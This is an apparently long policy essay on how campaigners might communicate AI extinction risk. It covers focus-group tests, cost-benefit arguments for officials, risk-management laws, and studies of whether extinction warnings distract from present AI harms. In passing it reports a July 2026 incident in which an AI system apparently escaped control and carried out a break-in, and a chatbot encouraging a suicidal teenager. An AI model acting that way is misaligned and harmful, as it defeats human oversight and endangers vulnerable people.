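Engagious, an American research firm, has tested the strategy more directly. In July and August 2026, it ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to catastrophic dangers, and finished with six proposals. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on AI chips.

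In the first round, participants backed all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues on an important point, because several of the proposals would affect the risk of extinction, and people who doubted that risk wanted them anyway. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general and preferred specific measures. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce any of the measures.

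Still, a moderator supplied the proposals in these focus groups. Participants who worried about children did not come up with chip controls on their own. The Nuclear Freeze had similarly broad support in polls, and Reagan still won in 1984. Engagious also did not ask participants to accept as large a sacrifice as the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

### Misleading people and trivialising the danger

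A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about children may mislead the people who join. Parents might feel used if they learned that the organisers saw their campaign as a step towards something else. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says of the residents fighting data centres, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." Residents who had spent months collecting signatures might resent being described that way.

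The usual reply is that politics always involves people who want the same law for different reasons. Campaigners don't have to pretend, because a person can care about both extinction and teenagers' safety. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their strategy. This is a good defence of campaigners who care about the harms they describe and would answer honestly if asked what worries them most. It doesn't defend a group that would abandon the parents once it had its testing law.

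Critics also object that the strategy makes extinction seem trivial by placing it beside lesser problems. If a leaflet lists electricity bills, fake videos, chatbots and the death of everyone on Earth, readers may take the last item for exaggeration, or for one more complaint about technology companies. They may then treat the danger as a consumer issue, to be handled with warning labels, parental controls and opt-out settings, even though individuals cannot opt out of extinction. Officials might also assign the subject to a consumer protection agency, whose staff would have no reason to know anything about superintelligence.

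Winning the smaller demand can also weaken the campaign for the larger one, as happened to the anti-nuclear movement after the test ban. A government that passed a popular law on chatbots could likewise say it had dealt with AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that shallow measures could "pacify public concern". They answer that campaigners must present each harm as evidence of a wider failure and keep campaigning after an early success. This is sensible advice, but it asks a lot of supporters who already have what they wanted.

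Defenders of starting with present concerns can reply that a campaign about extinction alone may produce no law to build on and win no supporters. It is also unclear whether associating extinction with these concerns makes it seem a smaller problem. Engagious put catastrophe at the end of a list that began with jobs and data centres, and in the second round many participants were horrified rather than amused, even though they kept mentioning *Terminator* and *2001*. But no group heard about catastrophe by itself, so we can't tell whether the list weakened the warning or strengthened it.

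### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

If one worry about AI makes people more open to other worries about it, a parent who starts out worried about chatbots may come to worry about superintelligence. The two concerns are related, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager despite its maker's intentions is a small example of a company failing to control what it has built.

Neuroscience News describes three online experiments in the United States and Britain in which political scientists at the University of Zurich had people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk or about harms such as discrimination. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. So people can hold both worries at once, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a broad coalition.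 But the strategy of starting from present concerns depends on worry about jobs or children leading to worry about extinction, and this doesn't follow from the finding.

Engagious planned to win trust by discussing present concerns and then use that trust to introduce catastrophic risks. In the first round, it also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard about. It reports a sizable effect and says that people stopped treating the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

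The two rounds were a few weeks apart and the script had changed in other ways, so the attack may not explain all of the difference. But the first round already covered jobs and children, and that was not enough to make catastrophe believable to conservatives. They seem to have needed an example of AI escaping control. A campaign that covers only present harms might win their support for testing and a kill switch, but it would give them little reason to accept a ban on superintelligence.

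## The case for persuading officials in the terms governments already use

Governments already spend money guarding against disasters that most voters never think about. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Netherlands decided to protect its most populous coast against a storm expected once in 10,000 years. In 1998 NASA, under pressure from Congress, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. It reached that target a couple of years late, and the effort did not require public protests.

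Some people who worry about existential risk want to handle the other hazards the same way. Officials have familiar tools for rare disasters. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with the monetary value of its benefits, risk registers rank hazards by likelihood and impact, and emergency plans assign people to deal with them. Once a hazard is part of these routines, somebody has to think about it each year, whether or not voters are worried. ControlAI also approaches legislators directly, but it opens with extinction and asks them to sign publicly, whereas a civil servant can assess a vaccine stockpile without discussing extinction or signing anything in public.

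### Why go to officials first?

Publicity may turn the subject into a party dispute. On divisive issues, voters often adopt the position of politicians they already support, so it helps if senior figures in both parties have agreed on a policy before most people have an opinion. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 local elected officials, about half in 2022 and half in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of what AI would do, but disagreed more about policy. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they might welcome a briefing.

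The same survey gives less support to the fear that publicity will divide the parties. Between its two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and public attention to AI grew enormously. Support for regulation rose among officials in both parties, but the gap between them narrowed because it rose much more among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured regulation by the second round. Other events may have contributed, and officials are not typical voters.

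Public alarm may also lead to poor rules, because politicians under pressure want to act quickly and visibly, such as by banning one notorious chatbot. A specialist with a few months free of that pressure could write a better law. In private meetings, advisers can also discuss details of engineered pathogens that it would be reckless to publish.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, give the fullest version of the argument. They start by rejecting the case made by many of their longtermist allies, who put great weight on how the distant future goes. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Many voters don't accept this, and no democracy would act on it for long, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices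 from living people for tiny reductions in risk. A government might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation.

Shulman and Thornley therefore leave future generations out, and argue that the deaths of present citizens are enough to justify much more spending. In its simplest form, the calculation is

benefit = population × reduction in risk × value of a statistical life.

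For the United States, with round numbers, this gives

340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.

The population is the number of people the government answers to, so deaths abroad are not counted. The reduction in risk is how much a policy lowers each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe, here 0.1 percentage points (for instance, from 2% to 1.9%). Multiplying the two gives 340,000 lives saved on average, although the policy would most likely save nobody and might save everyone.

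The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 of them, one extra death would be expected, and together they would receive an extra $10 million, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. American agencies get their figures mainly from wage comparisons like this. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, when judging whether safety measures were worth their cost.

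Shulman and Thornley's own total is lower because they choose assumptions that make their case harder to make. They consider only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion alive, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. Using a population of 330 million and the lowest official value per life, $7 million, they get 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything now and benefits only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

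They compare this with a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, or about $120 a year for each American. The package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. It passes a cost-benefit test even if they count only the benefit to Americans alive today, about $517 billion. With the assumptions they consider more realistic, including a cut in risk of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

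### Where does the probability come from?

The reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. They also have to estimate how much their package would lower that risk. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The claim is modest, but the thought experiment only restates the estimate.

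The judge Richard Posner had faced the same difficulty in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Physicists had considered whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, could produce exotic matter that would destroy the Earth, and had dismissed the danger as negligible. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or only about $100,000 for each person then alive. At that figure, even a one-in-10-million chance of extinction each year has an expected cost of $60 million a year. He thought this cost belonged in the accounts of the collider, which ran for another two decades.

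Posner also suggested doing the calculation in reverse, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the damage the disaster would do. The result is the cut in risk at which the spending breaks even. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If the government spends $100 million a year on preventing extinction, the money is well spent if it lowers the risk by at least about 1 in 34 million. This approach is useful with officials because they can say whether that figure seems too low without having to name a probability.

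On Shulman and Thornley's conservative assumptions, the same method shows that their package breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of 1.85%. A sceptic who puts the whole risk at only 0.05% would reject the package, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't cover the cost.

Shulman and Thornley's argument is stronger for pandemics, because officials can accept it without forecasting an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year, and cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that.

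There is no such record for AI, but AI safety and governance take up at most $10 billion of the package. That spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, and it is hard to rule out that research could achieve this.

The worldwide halt that MIRI wants is a different matter, because an honest analysis would have to count the medicines and economic growth that people might lose. If an official thinks a halt would cut the risk by ten percentage points, the simple formula gives a benefit of $340 trillion, roughly ten times what the United States produces in a year. An official who thinks it would cut the risk by 0.1 points might reject it. Officials using the same method would still disagree, as everyone else does, about how much a halt would reduce the risk.

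### Can a value from small risks cover everybody's death?

A value of $10 million per life describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, usually of around 1 in 10,000. It doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum, or could pay it to stay alive. As the risk grows, people run out of money to reduce it, so no government could collect the $340 trillion above. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is only ten times larger than the usual case, and the $120 a year that Shulman and Thornley ask for is affordable, so they apply the figure only modestly beyond its usual range.

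The other difficulty is that the value of a statistical life describes one person's death in a world that carries on. The formula adds up deaths as if they were separate. In a world of 9 billion people, a disaster that kills everyone therefore counts as only 1.8 times as bad as one that kills 5 billion, even if humanity would recover from the second. Many people who study existential risk think the difference is far greater, and for some that difference is the whole reason for their work.

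Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges meant to help a few survivors rebuild civilisation fail the ordinary cost-benefit test, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. They argue that governments should fund such refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists may try to persuade the public to want more, they say, but should not press governments in private to go beyond what the public wants. This limit is a safeguard, since people might reasonably distrust advisers who used modest arguments in public to get an extreme policy in private.

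### Do officials act on these sums?

American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since Reagan's presidency, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results. But that requirement covers only regulations, and Congress doesn't have to fund every programme that would pass the test.

Shulman and Thornley report that American funding for preventing pandemics has not increased much since COVID-19, though the pandemic should have been about as strong an argument for it as any event could be. One of President Biden's main spending bills originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but lawmakers removed the money before the bill passed as the Inflation Reduction Act. If officials acted on cost-benefit calculations, that money would have been among the last things they cut.

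Shulman and Thornley, who make the best argument for using the government's own terms, also call for a public campaign. They accept that politicians have little incentive to act, so they want advocates to draw attention to the danger and build enough public support to get it onto the agenda.

### Three attempts in law and planning

Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a classified assessment. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each hazard and score its likelihood and impact, and emergency planners use the results. Pandemic influenza ranked near the top for years, so Britain had plans and stockpiles for it. But in the 2017 edition, officials suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, and the official COVID-19 inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

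The register also doesn't distinguish extinction from much smaller disasters. In the 2023 edition, the highest band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a severe heatwave and the end of humanity could receive the same score. That edition did include AI, but as a long-term problem that might spread disinformation or harm competitiveness, so an extinction risk can appear on the register without any mention of extinction.

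The United States went further on paper. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved it by voice vote, according to the committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which mentions the abuse of AI as a potential emerging risk. By October the proposal was part of a long amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022), and it became law with that bill in December, probably without most voters noticing.

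The Act put existential risk into federal law, although it defines the term more narrowly than most researchers do, as the potential for human extinction. Its provisions in Title 6 of the US Code (Domestic Security) require the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other parts of government. The committee's version had given the work to a new body co-chaired by a representative of the president, so the final law assigned the subject to a somewhat lower level of government.

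The research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The next report is due in December 2033, ten years after the first deadline. That interval is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI. The Act has produced a serious official document, but doesn't require anyone to reduce the risks described in it.

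In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 tries to change how officials make ordinary decisions by requiring public bodies to consider long-term effects. It also created a commissioner who advises these bodies and reviews their work, and who can criticise them publicly but cannot overrule them. When the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport in 2019, supporters partly credited the Act, though the first minister also cited the cost of more than £1 billion. The law gives officials a reason to think about people who cannot vote yet, but it was not written with extinction in mind, and Welsh councils could do little about superintelligence.

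### Voters and disaster spending

Some evidence supports Leigh's claim that politics favours rescue over prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the president's party's share of the vote with federal spending on disasters in the preceding three years. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so the results depend on how spending and votes changed within each county.

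Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Only direct payments to people, such as compensation for lost crops, had this effect. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training, brought no detectable gain.

Yet preparedness was much better value than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage during one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. This is an average for projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project might prevent less damage per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

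Even a disaster doesn't keep people's attention for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, although that question was narrower. Airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was an exception because passengers could see it. Healy and Malhotra suspect that governments may have bought too much of it, which supports the worry that public pressure produces showy rules.

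Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred relief. They also described to respondents a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased support for the governor over three times as much as spending more on relief did. A second survey in 2023 also found that people favoured prevention, so the pandemic doesn't seem to explain the preference.

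People may overstate their support for prevention in surveys, but they have also voted for it. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with about 75% of all such measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. Relief follows disasters already in the news, but few reporters cover a new drainage channel. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study in which opposition stemmed from missing or mistaken information about the benefits.

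The two sets of findings are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured the effects of the government spending itself, while Gilens and colleagues measured the effects of telling people about it. Healy and Malhotra found that even large projects won no votes, but they had no data on press coverage.

### What this means for quiet persuasion

An official who prepares quietly for a disaster probably can't expect to win votes for it. Quiet persuasion can still succeed when a measure is cheap and has no opponents, as the search for asteroids was. But the programme is vulnerable when a new government looks for savings, because nobody would miss it.

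In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote held up 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties may explain this, but the result suggests that voters can reward preparation they have seen. The next administration cancelled the programme anyway, on the day in 2001 that an earthquake struck near Seattle. People there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

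Publicity might therefore protect a policy that began in private. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. An adviser could begin by showing legislators the polls.

The comparison with natural disasters makes persuading officials about AI look easier than it is, because some of the richest companies in the world profit from building the systems that AI advocates want governments to control. These companies also have far more access to ministers than the advocates do, as the count of British ministers' meetings showed. A rule that officials draft out of public view may be better written but weaker, because the people it would restrain took part in the discussions. Quiet persuasion seems most promising for pandemic preparedness, safety research and government-employed testers, and least promising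 for limits on what AI companies may build.

It is also too late to reach officials before the public has heard that AI might cause extinction. This makes it harder to keep political parties from taking sides. But when a civil servant presents a cost-benefit case, the minister will already have heard about the problem from voters, which was not true for COVID-19.

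## The case against extinction warnings in public debate

Two groups of critics who otherwise agree on little would rather campaigners did not talk to the public about extinction at all. Researchers and activists who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions often accept the distraction hypothesis, the idea that talk of extinction from AI draws concern away from the harms AI already causes. Conservatives and people in the technology industry are more likely to complain of a moral panic, meaning exaggerated public alarm about a supposed threat to society.

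### Harms that already have victims

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue that extinction warnings distract from the harm AI already causes. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. Reporters can interview the victims of these harms, and courts can compensate them. Porcha Woodruff, for instance, was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking because facial-recognition software had misidentified her.

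Hanna and Bender also object to the evidence behind the warnings. OpenAI said that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but it would not disclose the data, so outsiders could not check the claim. People who fear extinction then cite such reports, which Hanna and Bender call "junk science". Hanna and Bender think chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. On that view, a rogue superintelligence is a fantasy, and asking whether its probability is 1% or 10% makes no sense.

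The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in June 2023. They called talk of extinction a magician's sleight of hand, and wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". (The philosopher Huw Price quotes both remarks in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to attack them.) A machine that could end the world must be very powerful, so investors want a share in it and governments worry about falling behind. The firms that build it also become the obvious source of advice.

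Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction warnings can crowd out other concerns because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what to notice. If every witness at a legislature's limited hearings talks about superintelligence, facial recognition may never come up, even though nobody decided to ignore it. The essay also points out that a badly flawed AI system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being intelligent. Fixing today's unreliable systems would therefore reduce some of the larger dangers too.

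Scholars were making this complaint before ChatGPT was released. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. Many thought that stories of AI as saviour or destroyer kept the public from understanding what it could do, but the researchers did not test whether this was true.

### The charge of moral panic

In Townhall in September 2026, the conservative columnist Josh Hammer compares the fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and to the lockdowns and school closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. He accepts some rules, such as one to stop a chatbot from telling a troubled teenager how to harm herself, but thinks a full halt to AI development would be "nothing short of suicidal". Hammer knows that most Americans disagree with him. He quotes Edmund Burke, who held that a representative owes voters his own judgement as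 well as his effort, and he praises President Trump for calling the alarm a "hoax".

People in the industry have made similar arguments for years. In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its joke "Luddite award" to a group of AI alarmists that included Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. *Nature* then published an editorial defending their concerns as legitimate, according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*. In 2023 the journal told people to stop talking about doomsday.

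A stronger version of Hammer's case would start with the harm that warnings could do, about which he says little. If AI would add one percentage point a year to American economic growth, a five-year pause would leave output about 5% lower than it could have been, a loss of roughly $1.5 trillion a year. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by five years would lead to half a million deaths that it could have prevented. Fear can also outlast the event that caused it. Germany closed nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more coal than it would otherwise have needed, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

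If the United States stops developing superintelligence and China doesn't, Americans lose the growth and the world still gets superintelligence, built under a government that most Americans trust less than their own. MIRI wants the major powers to stop together, which would avoid this. But frightening voters puts pressure mainly on governments that hold competitive elections, so a successful public campaign might slow down the United States and not China.

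These are good reasons to think hard before stopping AI development, but weaker reasons for silence, since a country can debate a danger and still decide that the remedy would do too much harm. Calling the warnings a "moral panic" adds nothing to the argument, because it assumes that the danger is exaggerated, which is what the two sides disagree about. Hammer's description of the warnings as "a form of digital COVID-19" doesn't help show that the danger is exaggerated, since COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans.

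### Big bang, low bar

Price answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" and hopes editors will remember it as they remember that correlation is not causation. Price is hardly neutral, since he helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the rule is ordinary.

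Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating an imaginary one, so Price puts the burden on those who want to dismiss it.

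Price also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at its booster rocket supplier had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. He argues that the editors of *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out such a risk with that much confidence.

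Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgement. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is enough to justify action, anybody could demand anything by making up a big enough disaster. Price answers that experts can screen out invented disasters, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

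This only partly answers Hanna and Bender's point about speculation. They argue that the numbers come from people who have fooled themselves or are selling something, not that the risk is small. A claim with no evidence behind it doesn't meet even a low bar. When Price tells readers to listen to experts, he takes for granted who the experts are. Nobody, including the people who build AI systems, has a record of forecasting extinctions.

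Still, to leave extinction out of public debate safely, the critics would have to be confident that Hinton, Bengio and a large share of the researchers in the 2023 survey are all badly wrong. Showing that these people haven't proved their case is not enough. Some harms that were speculative when Hanna and Bender wrote have also since been documented. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was nowhere near extinction, but it had a victim, and it is hard to describe what the system did in a successful break-in as only producing plausible text.

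Price's rule also leaves out the cost of the response, which matters as much as the size of the disaster. Posner's method includes it by working backwards from the cost to the reduction in risk that would justify it. A $100 million inquiry would need to lower the risk only minutely. With American lives valued at $10 million each, a pause costing $1.5 trillion a year for twenty years, or $30 trillion in total, would have to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. Somebody who puts the whole risk at 5% might accept that it would, but somebody who puts it at 0.5% could not. Modest evidence is therefore enough to justify hearings, research and newspaper articles, but a worldwide halt needs much stronger evidence than "big bang, low bar" suggests.

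The first group of critics objects that warnings use up public attention. Price wants people to care about present and future harms together, because the same laws and regulators will have to deal with both. This is sensible if the public has enough attention for both kinds of harm, but the critics believe it doesn't.

### Do extinction headlines distract readers?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people. Campaigners for broad coalitions like to cite these University of Zurich experiments, but the details are less clear-cut than the title suggests.

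Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies in 2024, recruiting through Prolific and balancing each sample for ideology and gender. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

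In each study, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in topic.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question mixed two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the scale.

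| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

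An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, testing 69 hypotheses at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce three or four false positives by chance.

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first study, the headlines also raised concern about immediate harms rather than distracting from them. People in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

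In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. The distraction hypothesis predicts this effect, perhaps because a biased hiring tool looks minor compared with extinction. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just over the conventional limit of 0.05, so a slightly less strict adjustment would have made the result statistically significant. There was also weak evidence in the same study that people thought immediate harms more likely after reading about extinction.

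Study 3 was larger and did not replicate the fall. Judging from its p-value, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect among Americans looks unlikely. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so British readers might still react differently. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" concern about present ones.

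Unlike a MaxDiff test, the ratings also can't show which concerns people would drop if they had to choose, and a shortage of attention would do harm by forcing that choice. Participants answered in the same session as they read the headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. And most of what the critics fear would happen in institutions, where an editor has limited space on the front page even if readers can worry about both facial recognition and extinction.

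### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides some evidence about newsrooms. The researchers collected English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to sort the harms in 12,385 of them into seven categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

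In the United States, 37% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, and 31% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Only 20% covered failures and limits of AI systems. That category includes unreliable chatbots as well as AI escaping human control, so the share about loss of control must have been smaller. Present harms also received the most coverage in the other five countries. Extinction clearly did not dominate free news coverage, but paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from reading most of the articles they had found.

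They report totals for the whole period, though, so they can't show the kind of change that the distraction argument claims, such as a fall in coverage of discrimination after the open letters of 2023.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, go through the distraction argument step by step and find it largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) For example, they doubt that talk of extinction attracted investors. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and probably also explains the surge of interest in extinction. They also cite Google searches and grants as signs that work on present harms did not suffer.

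The search data run from January 2022 to late 2023. When searches about extinction from AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by about the same amount, and most other topics showed no clear change. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in the year after ChatGPT's release.

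The grants are easier to interpret, and they show that money for work on present harms did not dry up quickly after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years. It also gave DAIR, Hanna's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The League might also have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The researcher who compiled the figures leans towards the extinction side and called each piece of evidence weak by itself.

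Governments' actions give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more extreme dangers. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if extinction warnings had distracted him. At the Bletchley Park summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects connected with extinction. The organisers reasoned that an international meeting should take up global dangers and leave matters such as bias to national law. That is reasonable, but it still left less time at the summit for problems such as biased software.

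In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks the distraction worked in Europe. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks never mentions the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed for a weaker AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

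Events happened roughly in that order, but that doesn't show that the warnings weakened the Act. Governments that wanted lighter rules in late 2023, including France and Germany, mostly talked about competing with America and China, while people worried about extinction lobbied for stricter rules on the largest models. Europe's experience suggests that Hanna and Bender have more to fear from Hammer's arguments about growth and national advantage than from people who warn of extinction.

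### Why would a company warn about its own product?

Both groups of critics distrust the company heads who say AI could kill everyone but keep building it. Kayser-Bril compares them with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies play up future dangers to make present ones look small. Hammer suspects Musk of regulatory capture, in which a firm helps shape rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

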